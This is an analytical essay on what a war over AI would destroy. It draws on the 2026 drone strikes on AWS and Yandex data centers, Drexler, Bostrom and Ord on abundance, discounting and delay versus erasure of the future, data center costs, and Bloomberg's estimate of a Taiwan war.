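# What a War over AI Would Destroy: Present Assets and the Future's Potential

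## What does a war over AI put at risk?

A war over artificial intelligence (AI) is one that states fight to gain a lead in the technology or to keep a rival from gaining one. Such a war could destroy data centers, the large buildings full of computers in which AI systems run, but their owners could rebuild them. It could also grow into a nuclear war after which nobody builds data centers for a very long time, perhaps ever. AI development would then stop, and the world would lose whatever it would have produced. On some views of where AI is heading, that would be worth far more than everything that exists today.

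Two wars of 2026 show what rebuilding involves, although neither was about AI. In March, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a site in Bahrain. A second Bahraini site was damaged in April. Khaleej Times's *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that by mid-September AWS still could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three Emirati zones. Most Bahrain customers had moved their work elsewhere before the April damage, but AWS said it had run out of ways to recover whatever they had left behind. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has nonetheless generally continued, with sharply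 higher insurance costs and some delays.

Yandex, the Russian technology company, may find it harder to rebuild. In October Ukrainian drones hit three of its data centers within a week and forced two to shut down completely, as Antoniuk reported in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). One of the closed sites houses two of the three supercomputers the company uses to develop its AI model, according to a bdnews24 article, *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Nobody outside the company has confirmed whether the supercomputers were damaged. If they were, Centrum.cz, in *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra*, expects them to be very difficult to replace, because chips are scarce everywhere and sanctions make them expensive to import into Russia.

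Such buildings matter to AI because they provide compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Developers train a system by running enormous numbers of calculations that adjust a long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the system does its tasks well. The weights are the trained system, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. A model therefore survives a fire that destroys a data center if a copy is stored in another country. Chips, however, have to be manufactured in factories called fabs, and most of the fabs that can make the most advanced chips are in Taiwan.

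### Present assets and future potential

Present assets are the people, buildings, machines, chips, institutions and stored knowledge that exist when a war begins. Future potential is the value above today's level that people could reach if development continues. It includes any good that might come from superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Even at peace, people might waste this potential or build AI that does great harm.

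The distinction does not imply that either loss is morally worse. A war that killed millions would be a catastrophe even if it left the prospects of AI untouched. But the two losses have to be measured differently. Surveyors can count wrecked buildings and the dead, while a loss of potential has to be measured against a future that nobody will see. A loss of potential can take three forms.

- **Delay:** the same future arrives, but later. Suppose a strike burns many of the world's AI chips, the fabs need two years to replace them, and everything afterwards happens as it would have, two years behind.
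- **Lasting reduction:** a future arrives, but it stays worse than the one that was possible before the war. Advanced AI might come to a world that the war has left permanently more repressive, for instance.
- **Erasure:** the richer future never arrives, through extinction or a collapse without recovery.

Erasure of future potential differs from delay because it is permanent, and the scale of the destruction does not determine whether a loss is permanent. If civilization collapsed and the survivors' descendants took three centuries to rebuild, but then reached the future that had been open before, the loss of potential would count as a delay, however terrible those centuries were. It would count as a lasting reduction if they recovered only to a poorer state and stayed there. People living in the ruins could not tell which kind of loss they had suffered.

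### Three kinds of war

A *limited attack* is a strike confined to AI infrastructure, such as data centers, power supply or chip factories. A state might carry one out or only threaten to. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence, states would threaten to sabotage one another's projects aimed at AI dominance. The strikes on AWS and Yandex are the closest real cases, but both were part of wider wars, and the sites also served banks, delivery firms and ordinary websites.

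A *Taiwan war* is a conventional war between the United States and China over Taiwan that halts the island's chip production. It would kill a great many people and severely reduce the supply of new advanced chips, but most of the chips already installed elsewhere would keep running.

A *general nuclear war* is a large exchange of nuclear weapons between major powers. It would destroy cities, along with the engineers, universities, power grids and trading links that any rebuilding would depend on.

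### Why a larger total weakens the motive to fight

If AI can make everyone vastly richer, fighting over who gets the larger share seems not worth the risk. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued this since at least a London talk (Drexler 2018), and he summarizes the argument in a later essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). "Paretotopian" comes from "Pareto-preferred", the economists' term for a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

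He starts with a fixed stock of resources, where whatever one side gains the other must lose. He measures their value on a logarithmic scale, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If the total grows by half, both sides can gain, but each still has a strong reason to try to take most of it, because a side that takes 90% does very well while the other ends up worse off than it began. If the total grows a thousandfold, even the side with the small share ends up far better off than it began. Taking most of the resources then adds little value over a fair division, and trying to do so invites a conflict in which that side could lose everything.

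Drexler expects the growth to come from automation. In his report *Reframing superintelligence* (2019), he describes AI as a widening range of services that could come to cover any human task, including the research that improves AI. The factor of a thousand is his example, and he gives no date for it. For comparison, he puts the usual growth of the world economy at 3.5% a year. At that rate, the economy would grow by half in about 12 years and a thousandfold in about 200.

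Drexler draws curves but does not calculate how much risk a greedy actor should accept. The arithmetic below is not his, though it uses his set-up. Two actors each hold 0.5 of a total of 1, and an actor's gain is the base-10 logarithm of its new holding divided by its old one.

If the total grows to 1.5, an equal share lifts an actor from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of log 1.5, or 0.176. A 90% share lifts it to 1.35, a gain of log 2.7, or 0.431. Suppose the actor can try to seize the 90% share by force, and that the attempt fails with probability *p*, leaving the actor at 0.5. The attempt has a higher expected gain than the equal share if (1 − *p*) × 0.431 is more than 0.176. This holds for any *p* below about 59%, so on these terms a fight can be worth starting even when the actor is more likely to lose than win.

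If the total grows to 1,000 instead, an equal share is 500, a gain of log 1,000, or 3.0. A 90% share is 900, a gain of log 1,800, or 3.255. The same comparison gives a tolerable risk of about 8%. The other side, left with a tenth of the total, would hold 100, which is 200 times its starting share. A tenth of 1.5 would be 0.15, less than a third of what it started with.

The gap between the two prizes is 0.255 in both cases. In this model, growth does not make the larger share less appealing, and the tolerable risk falls only because the actor now stakes 3.0 on the attempt instead of 0.176. Drexler concedes in a footnote that under a strict logarithm every doubling has equal value, whereas most people would care far more about doubling a modest income than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. If leaders feel the same way about national wealth, the tolerable risk is lower than 8%.

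Other assumptions raise the acceptable risk. An actor that values every unit of resources equally, as a general staff might when counting missiles, would accept a risk of about 44% even with the thousandfold total. Drexler's argument also assumes that leaders make a single decision with the whole expansion in view. If the total instead grew by half 17 times, it would still increase about a thousandfold, but a government that considered only the next step would face the 59% calculation every time.

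### Status, power and security

Some of what states want does not grow with total wealth. Status is the clearest example, since positional goods have value only because others have less of them. Drexler thinks abundance softens this problem because large gaps in wealth can coexist with high living standards for all. In his 2018 talk, he described billionaires building starships while the world's poor had orbital spacecraft. That may satisfy people who want both wealth and high rank, but not an actor that cares only about its share. If such an actor fights for 90% and the war wipes out the gains for both sides, its share is still half, so it has lost nothing it values.

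The wish for power over others is harder still to address, and Drexler calls it "problematic" without offering a cure in that essay. Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, gives each side 95 points for cooperating, while a struggle for dominance gives the winner 100 and the loser −100, so a bid for dominance makes sense only if the chance of losing is below 2.5%. But he admits that the narrow gap between 95 and 100 counts only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil". If victory is worth 150, the tolerable risk rises to 22%. This matters for a war over Taiwan because Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory, and Chinese leaders don't measure its worth as a share of future output.

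Security is the most serious caveat. A government may want a larger share only because it fears what a rival would do with one, and Drexler accepts in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that abundance changes motives without making anyone safe. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) considers a state that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing the race. Such a state might see a threat to its existence and turn to extreme measures, including nuclear ones. The worked example doesn't cover this case, because in it any state that keeps the peace is certain to get an equal share. If a government thought that peace carried a 10% chance of losing the gains, it would accept a risk of up to 17% in a bid for a 90% share, about twice the earlier figure. Drexler's remedy is defensive weapons and mutual inspection, both of which he expects advanced AI to make far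 more effective. He may be right, but the danger comes before the technology that the remedy depends on, which nobody has yet built.

### What a failed gamble costs

Even for an actor with none of these other motives, the 8% depends on the premise that war puts the expansion itself at risk. Drexler gives "global destruction" as his example of what conflict might lead to, but many wars would destroy much less. The table keeps the thousandfold total and the logarithmic scale and changes only what the actor has left after a failed bid for 90%.

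| What failure leaves the actor | Loss of potential | Highest risk at which the bid still pays |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of 1,000, late, and worth a tenth less for the wait | Delay | 46% |
| An equal share of a total of only 100 | Lasting reduction | 20% |
| Today's holding, forever | Erasure, with present assets spared | 8% |
| A tenth of today's holding, forever | Erasure, with most present assets destroyed | 6% |

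The 8% figure assumes a war that ends development for good but leaves everything else standing, which is hard to picture. In the more realistic case, where the war also destroys nine tenths of what the actor now owns, the tolerable risk falls only to 6%, because that destruction adds 1.0 on the logarithmic scale to the 3.0 of lost gains. For an actor that expects to reach only 1.5 times its present holdings, the same destruction cuts the tolerable risk from 59% to 18%. A leader who expects ordinary growth is therefore restrained mainly by the fear of losing what the country already has, while one who expects a thousandfold expansion is restrained almost entirely by the fear of losing future gains. The model fails for extinction. The logarithm of zero has no finite value, so the formula rules out even the smallest risk, which is a defect of the formula and not a guide to policy.

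Drexler's argument is weakest when losing the war only means delay. If the loser still receives its share after a few years, the 8% threshold does not apply, and the table's 46% assumes that the wait reduces the share's value by a tenth. The actual reduction depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a decision-maker gives less weight to later benefits. If the wait reduced the share's value by only a hundredth, the bid would be worthwhile at any risk below 89%, and the promise of abundance would do little to deter a war that only postponed it.

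## How much worse is losing the future than reaching it late?

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a delay of about two years removes a tenth of the future's value. At 1%, the delay must last ten and a half years to remove as much, and at 0.1%, more than a century. The same arithmetic gives the break-even probability, which is the chance of erasure that would be as bad as a given delay.

### Deriving the break-even probability

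The present worth of the whole future potential, *V*, is the sum of the value each future year would have above today's level, discounted by how far away the year is. A decision-maker with discount rate *r* multiplies the extra value of a year *t* years ahead by e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At 5%, a benefit ten years away counts for 61% of what it would count for today.

If a war delays the entire path by *d* years, whatever would have come in year *t* comes in year *t* + *d*. Its weight falls from e^(−rt) to e^(−r(t+d)), which is e^(−rd) times the old weight. Because that factor is the same for every year, the delayed future is worth e^(−rd) × *V*, and the loss from the delay is (1 − e^(−rd)) × *V*.

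Erasure destroys all of *V*, so a chance *p* of erasure is an expected loss of *p* × *V*. This equals the loss from delay when *p* = 1 − e^(−rd).

| Discount rate | Break-even for a 1-year delay | 3 years | 10 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 14% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 26% |

The result does not depend on *V*, because a richer future makes delay and erasure worse in the same proportion. Believing in an enormous future therefore does not by itself give anyone more reason to fear erasure than delay, but being patient does. To someone who discounts at 5%, a war certain to set everything back three years is as bad as a 14% chance of losing the future altogether. At 0.1%, it is as bad as a chance of about 1 in 330. The last column shows the three-century collapse imagined earlier. At 5%, arriving three centuries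 late is practically the same as never arriving, so only a patient person has much reason to care whether the survivors' descendants recover.

Most wars that threatened erasure would also cause delay. Suppose a war would certainly cause a three-year delay and had a 2% chance of causing erasure. At an annual rate of 0.1%, the delay reduces *V* by 0.3% and the risk of erasure reduces it by another 2%. At 5%, the delay reduces *V* by 14% and the risk adds less than 2%. Two people who agreed on every fact about the war but used different rates could therefore disagree about whether the delay or the risk of erasure was worse.

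The formula assumes that the world stays at today's level during the delay, because *V* counts only value above that level. A real war would push the world lower, and the destroyed cities and lost lives would be a further loss, as would the lives of everyone now living if erasure comes through extinction. The formula also assumes that *V* is finite. If value grew by 3.5% a year forever and the discount rate were 1%, *V* would be infinite and the comparison would be meaningless. A third assumption is that war delays the path of future value without changing its shape. A war that also made every later year 1% worse would reduce *V* by a further 1% at any discount rate, which for the most patient judge in the table is more than three times the loss from the delay. Finally, *V* has to be positive, since someone who expects advanced AI to make the world worse than it is today would welcome the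 delay.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

People who don't discount at all get far smaller break-even probabilities. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space late. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. Machines built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, so a century of delay would mean forgoing about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. His more cautious estimate, for readers who doubt that simulations can be people, assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

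Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these figures seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most, so even a long delay would waste only a tiny part of the future. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it, by wiping out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reducing its potential. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

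He does not show the division, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the future lasts *T* years at a steady level and nobody discounts it, a delay of *d* years loses the fraction *d*/*T* of the total. If *T* is a billion years, a 10-million-year delay loses one percent of the total, and a three-year delay is as bad as a three-in-a-billion chance of erasure.

Discounting the future makes this exchange rate far smaller. At a discount rate of 1% a year, avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of one year, and at 5% it is worth about ten weeks. Bostrom writes that his view could allow for some discounting. That may be true of his claim that delay wastes an enormous amount, but not of the 10-million-year figure. He also has to assume that every additional happy life adds value, however many others there are.

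The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out that Bostrom used the phrase for the value lost through delay, but writers now typically use it for the value lost through extinction.

### Moving the curve or changing it

A delay would lose little of the future's value, even if humanity never made up the lost time. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why with a graph in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so that everything happens sooner, and a delay shifts it to the right. Other events lower the whole curve or cut it off.

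Suppose humanity's end has a fixed date, such as the day the sun burns out. Advancing progress by one year then replaces a year at today's level with one at the final level. The gain is roughly the difference in value between those two years, whether the future lasts a million years or a billion. A three-year delay replaces three years at the final level with three at today's. If the two levels are close, the delay loses almost nothing. If the final level is vastly higher, the loss is vast in absolute terms but is still only three years' worth out of the total. Bostrom's argument has this structure because the stars burn down at the same rate however late anyone reaches them.

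Ord considers a species that lasts a million years, most of them at a high, steady level of value. Bringing its progress forward by a year is worth about as much as improving its odds of surviving the present dangers by one in a million, which he thinks would be much easier. A lasting reduction in the future's value is like erasure in that its harm grows with both how good the future would be and how long it would last. A war that made every later year 1% worse would do as much harm as a 1% chance of erasure or, for Ord's million-year species, a delay of 10,000 years.

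The end date may not be fixed, though. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers the possibility that progress causes the end, perhaps through a weapon more destructive and easier to obtain than nuclear bombs. A three-year delay would then postpone the end by three years. Humanity would have the same future plus three extra years at today's level, so a peaceful delay would be a small gain. Ord likens an advancement in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving; a delay would be like hearing an early track twice.

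He takes no position on which ending is more likely, but a fixed end date can matter even if it is unlikely. He calculates that if humanity's final years are ten times as good as the present, an advancement does more good than harm on average, and a delay more harm than good, once the chance of a fixed end date exceeds 10%. If the final years were a thousand times as good, the threshold would be 0.1%.

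In both Ord's curve and the break-even formula, a delay sets back all of civilization at once. A limited attack would delay AI, but medicine, law and farming would carry on much as before. Unless nearly all future value depends on AI, the table overstates the loss from such a delay.

### People who are already alive

Bostrom's trillions of lives count as a loss only if it is bad for a happy person never to exist. Person-affecting views deny this, holding that an outcome can be bad only for people who exist or will exist anyway. On these views, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of the people it kills. In practice, the views cover little more than the people alive today because, as Bostrom notes, nearly any large event changes which children parents conceive. Hardly anyone born long after a war would also have been born without it.

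He recognized in 2003 that speed matters on such views. If advanced technology came too late to benefit anyone now alive, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of these people, a loss he considered comparable to those from poverty and disease. But if the technology might halt aging within their lifetimes, some of them would die before it arrived with every year of delay.

Bostrom (2026) worked the case out 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence at once is better for the people now alive than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence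 added only 20 years to their lives, the threshold would be 33%. He weighs this danger against the 170,000 people who die every day without superintelligence.

Delaying a launch also allows time for safety research. Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that everyone faces a constant yearly risk of death before the launch, equivalent to a life expectancy of 40 years, and that the risk of catastrophe shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. If safety work cuts that risk by a tenth every year, the best time to launch is immediately when the risk starts at 5%, after about eight months when it starts at 20%, and after 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. So even on this view, some delay can be worthwhile if the extra time makes AI safer. Earlier, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found it surprisingly easy for a risk of a few percent to be a rational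 gamble for humanity. He warned that actors who valued only their own survival should be willing to accept more risk.

Bostrom does not estimate the damage a war would do, but his assumptions fit the break-even formula exactly. Each person's chance of surviving a delay of *d* years is e^(−d/40), so the death rate, 2.5% a year, replaces the discount rate. A three-year delay is then as bad as a 7.2% chance that superintelligence never comes and everyone lives out an ordinary life. If erasure also killed everyone at once, the break-even would be 7.0%. Even without any impatience, this ethic gives a break-even more than 20 million times the three in a billion that followed from *Astronomical Waste*.

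But the 2.5% annual rate is too high for the next few years, because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die old. Applied to about 8.2 billion people, it would mean about 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Three years at the lower rate would mean about 186 million deaths, or 2.3% of everyone alive, so a break-even of around 2% is more realistic.

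A strike that hit only machines and killed nobody could still lead to more deaths than the Second World War by delaying superintelligence for three years. This would be true only if superintelligence were safe, its cures reached nearly everyone, including the poor, soon after it arrived, and there were no other way to get those cures. Bostrom accepts that an anti-aging breakthrough from another source could justify a much longer wait. If everyone already had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the break-even for a three-year delay would be about 0.2%.

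*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a narrower case than the mathematician Olle Haggstrom suggests in *Full speed ahead*, where he reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he does not claim the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. The 97% figure also assumes that a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their next one. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he gives extra years less value, the best waiting times become somewhat longer.

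### The case for and against discounting welfare

Someone who cares about future generations as much as the present one still has to choose *r*, and the break-even for a three-year delay ranges from 14% to almost nothing depending on that choice. Economists have good reason to discount money, since a dollar received early can earn interest, and later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. But these reasons do not apply to *V*, as Ord points out, because *V* is a sum of welfare, and a toothache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today.

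Discounting welfare itself means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. People seem to show it in their own lives when they take one treat today over two next week, although Ord suspects that this may be weakness of will. He cites evidence that people choosing for others, such as their children or future generations, are roughly indifferent to timing. A constant discount rate also has results that are hard to accept over long periods. At 5% a year, one death now outweighs 70 billion deaths 500 years from now. Ord reports a consensus against pure time preference among moral philosophers, and the economists Arthur Pigou, Frank Ramsey and Roy Harrod also rejected it.

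Defenders of discounting reply that a rate of zero, which counts every later generation in full, could justify ruinous sacrifices today for a tiny benefit repeated over a million years. That is a good reason to limit how much anyone is morally required to sacrifice, but it does not show that later suffering matters less.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans had the more technical worry that, without discounting, value over an endless future adds up to infinity, so nobody can say which of two policies is better. Ord avoids this problem by assuming that the future is finite, however long, and he observes that discounting does not solve it either if value grows exponentially without limit. Bostrom, however, doubts in a footnote that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, can keep rejecting discounting if their actions might affect infinitely many people.

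Risk justifies some discounting even for a perfectly patient person. If humanity might die out in any given year whatever anyone does, people are less likely to be around to enjoy a later benefit. Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 1,000 per century, which corresponds to a discount rate of at most 0.001% a year and a break-even of 0.003% for a three-year delay. Human-made dangers are larger. The 0.1% row of the table fits someone who expects roughly a one-in-ten chance of extinction per century, but the 5% row would require a chance above 99%. Risk alone cannot justify a rate that high. Little else can either when we discount welfare rather than money, because the case for pure time preference is weak.

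### How impatient governments are

A government can discount the future at a rate that is hard to defend philosophically. Suppose a leader has a one-in-five chance of losing office each year and cares only about what happens before then. That amounts to a discount rate of about 22% a year, which makes a three-year delay as bad as a 49% chance of losing the future entirely. For a leader with a one-in-20 chance of losing office each year, the same delay is as bad as a 14% chance of losing it. These examples are hypothetical, but they show how far the rate can depend on job security, which has no bearing on what the future is worth.

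Real impatience may not follow a constant rate. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who decides to go in and then balks at the cold water, which a constant rate could explain only if it were around 50% a minute. People often discount steeply over the near term and much more gently after that, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. A government that did the same would see a three-year delay to something due next year as a disaster and the same delay to something due in 2060 as trivial, although at a constant rate both delays remove the same share of the value.

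Governments also care mostly about their own citizens. Ord notes that for a decision-maker partial to one country, the end that matters is the end of that country. Such a leader would see their country's destruction as erasing the future even if the rest of humanity flourished, and might see a rival's rule as a lasting reduction in the future's value even if it left most people better off.

Impatience does not make extinction acceptable, because people would also lose what they already have. Adding a 3% discount rate to Bostrom's model raises the break-even risk for a three-year delay from 7.2% to 15% if erasure lets everyone live out an ordinary life. If erasure kills everyone at once, the break-even risk falls from 7.0% to 6.7%. At a 3% rate, the 40 ordinary years are worth 18 and the 1,400 years are worth 33, so the life an impatient person would have had anyway makes up more than half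 of what they would lose in extinction.

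## What would attacks on data centers and chip factories destroy?

A government that heavily discounts the future will judge a war mainly by what it destroys immediately. The best evidence for data centers comes from Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, which began on March 1, 2026.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

Each AWS region contains several availability zones that back one another up, and each zone consists of one or more data centers. On March 1, at about 4:30 p.m. local time, "objects" struck a data center in one of the UAE region's three zones and started a fire, according to an AWS notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut the building's power, including its generators, while it fought the fire. In Bahrain, a drone struck near an AWS site and damaged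 it.

About 60 AWS services went down. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that these included the services most others depend on, such as rented servers, file storage and databases. Many customers had prepared for the loss of one zone by keeping a second copy of their systems in another. Those plans failed because the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once.

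The fires and the efforts to put them out added to the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that fire suppression flooded some equipment and that cooling systems broke down. Water can ruin servers that the blast never reached, so damage to the building is a poor guide to how much a data center has lost.

For months, AWS kept extending its estimate of how long recovery would take. It first expected to restore connections within several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day. By March 3 it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that on April 30 AWS estimated the UAE region needed several more months, and its status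 page still listed 37 disrupted services there. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that repairs were risky because the truce might collapse, and that a worldwide chip shortage could delay replacement parts.

How much customers lost depended on whether they had copies elsewhere and how soon they moved. Kong, whose software manages traffic between applications, had part of its Middle East service running from another region by the evening of March 2, though its customers could not yet change their settings, according to its incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Customers in Bahrain had about a month to do the same before the April strike took the whole region offline. The database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that its customers' systems in Bahrain could no longer be moved, backed up or restored.

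The permanent losses that AWS admitted in September also include data in the UAE. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that anything stored only in the UAE zone that AWS cannot restore is gone. AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones. It has promised news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027. EnterpriseAM was still citing those September updates in late October.

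### What the strikes say about AI clusters

These were general cloud sites, so they are an imperfect guide to what would happen to a training cluster, the linked chips on which a developer trains an AI system. But a cluster has much the same physical weaknesses, since it also needs power and cooling and can be damaged by fire and water. AWS's experience shows that a partly damaged site can stay out of service for more than half a year even when its owner is one of the richest companies in the world.

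A cloud site holds the only copy of some customers' records, and no amount of money could restore them if they were destroyed. An AI developer with copies of its model weights and code abroad might lose very little knowledge, and its main loss would be the chips. A large training run needs tens of thousands of AI chips wired together, and few sites have that many to spare, whereas a bank can move its website to a modest number of ordinary servers abroad. The Gulf strikes give little idea of how many chips an attack would destroy, because AWS's updates describe lost services and data but don't give the number of machines wrecked.

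The UAE government may spread its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country rather than build it in one place, EnterpriseAM reports, citing Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that officials have also hinted at underground data centers, which would be better protected against drones but cost more.

### What a large AI data center costs

The industry measures its largest sites by the electricity they use. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a data center of that size at $38 billion. The research firm Bernstein estimates $40.5 billion for the same generation of Nvidia chips. It expects the cost to rise to $47 billion with Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, according to Exame's *Novo sistema de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026).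 In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost at $50 billion to $60 billion, rising soon to between $80 billion and $100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026). In October he said $50 billion, including land and power, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reports. Huang sells the most expensive part of these buildings, so the independent estimates are safer to rely on.

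Bernstein's estimate also shows how much of the money goes on chips. The site would hold 3,557 racks (cabinets of linked processors) at about $9.1 million each. *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*, an article by 許 on the Taiwanese financial news site Cnyes, breaks down the cost of a rack. Multiplying these costs by the number of racks gives the following approximate totals.

| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Cost | Share |
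|---|---|---|
| AI processors | $14 billion | 30% |
| Memory and storage | $11 billion | 24% |
| Networking and everything else in the racks | $7 billion | 14% |
| Land, buildings, substations and cooling plant | $15 billion | 32% |

AI processors alone make up 30% of the cost, and including memory and storage brings the share for chips to a little over half. A Morgan Stanley forecast supports the 30% figure. The bank expects Nvidia to charge $55,000 per processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The 72 processors in a rack would therefore cost $3.96 million, close to Bernstein's figure of $4 million. Epoch AI says that servers account for 60% of a one-gigawatt site's total cost of ownership, but that total also includes running costs.

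The loss also depends on the equipment's age. Bernstein spreads the cost over six years, so a site worth $47 billion when new is worth about half that on paper after three. An attack on an older site therefore destroys less book value, although the owner would have to pay today's prices to replace it. A strike that cut only the power supply might destroy less than a tenth as much value as one that burned the racks, and still leave every chip idle until someone repaired the connection.

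Rebuilding a data center can be quick if the chips are available. Quartz (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's research, reported that xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was aiming to reach one gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest schedule among the five sites of that size due in 2026. Nvidia claims that a new line of preassembled units, due in early 2027, will cut installation at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. Neither figure includes time spent waiting for chips to be made.

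Export controls could also make destroyed chips harder to replace. The UAE's two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, can buy advanced American chips without an export license only until April 6, 2027, unless Washington decides otherwise or they become American companies, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). If a strike destroyed their chips after that date, they might need Washington's approval to replace them.

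### The cost of a Taiwan war

A war over Taiwan would do far more economic damage, most of it far from the island. In a model published in February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a Chinese invasion that drew in the United States would reduce world output by about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, in the first year. The complete destruction of a finished five-gigawatt campus, which would cost about $235 billion at Bernstein's price, would amount to roughly 2% of that loss.

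The model estimates the damage through three channels.

The first is chips. Industries that use them directly, such as electronics, cars and machinery, produce 5.3% of the world's output, or almost $6 trillion a year. Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the supply of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating, and 31% of the supply of less advanced ones. Bloomberg Economics assumes that China would also stop its own exports, removing another 32% of the less advanced supply, and that factories elsewhere would run short of Taiwanese materials and packaging. It also assumes that a missing chip stops production just as a missing engine would, so output falls in line with supply. Under these assumptions, production outside China falls by 75% in advanced electronics and by 65% in the other chip-using industries.

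In the trade channel, all trade between the United States and China stops, American allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. Where an industry suffers from both a chip shortage and lost exports, the model counts only the larger loss to avoid double-counting. The financial channel is a jump in market uncertainty about as large as the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

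The direct loss in chip-using industries can account for at most about 4 of the 9.6 percentage points, because three quarters of 5.3% is 4%. The rest comes from their suppliers, trade and markets. That helps explain why countries that make few advanced chips would still suffer badly. Output would fall by 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan and 10.9% in the European Union.

Bloomberg Economics also modeled a year-long blockade in which China cuts the island off without invading it.

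| First-year fall in output | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

The 40% for Taiwan is an assumption based on losses in other modern wars, not a result from the model. It hardly affects the world total. Taiwan produces less than 1% of the world's output, so even losing its entire economy would, by itself, take less than one percentage point off the total.

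### What the $10.6 trillion leaves out

Bloomberg Economics assumes that the war stays within the Asia-Pacific, that neither the United States nor China attacks the other's homeland, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. It warns that a real war would carry a significant risk of escalating in each of these ways. Its $10.6 trillion figure is therefore the cost of a war that both sides contain, not an average over the ways such a war might go.

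Even for a contained war, the estimate could be too high or too low. Bloomberg Economics thinks the fighting might last only a few months but counts a full year for simplicity, and stockpiles of chips could reduce the loss. But the American figure leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, and share prices that depend on hopes for AI could fall further than the model allows. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the world's loss would exceed 15%.

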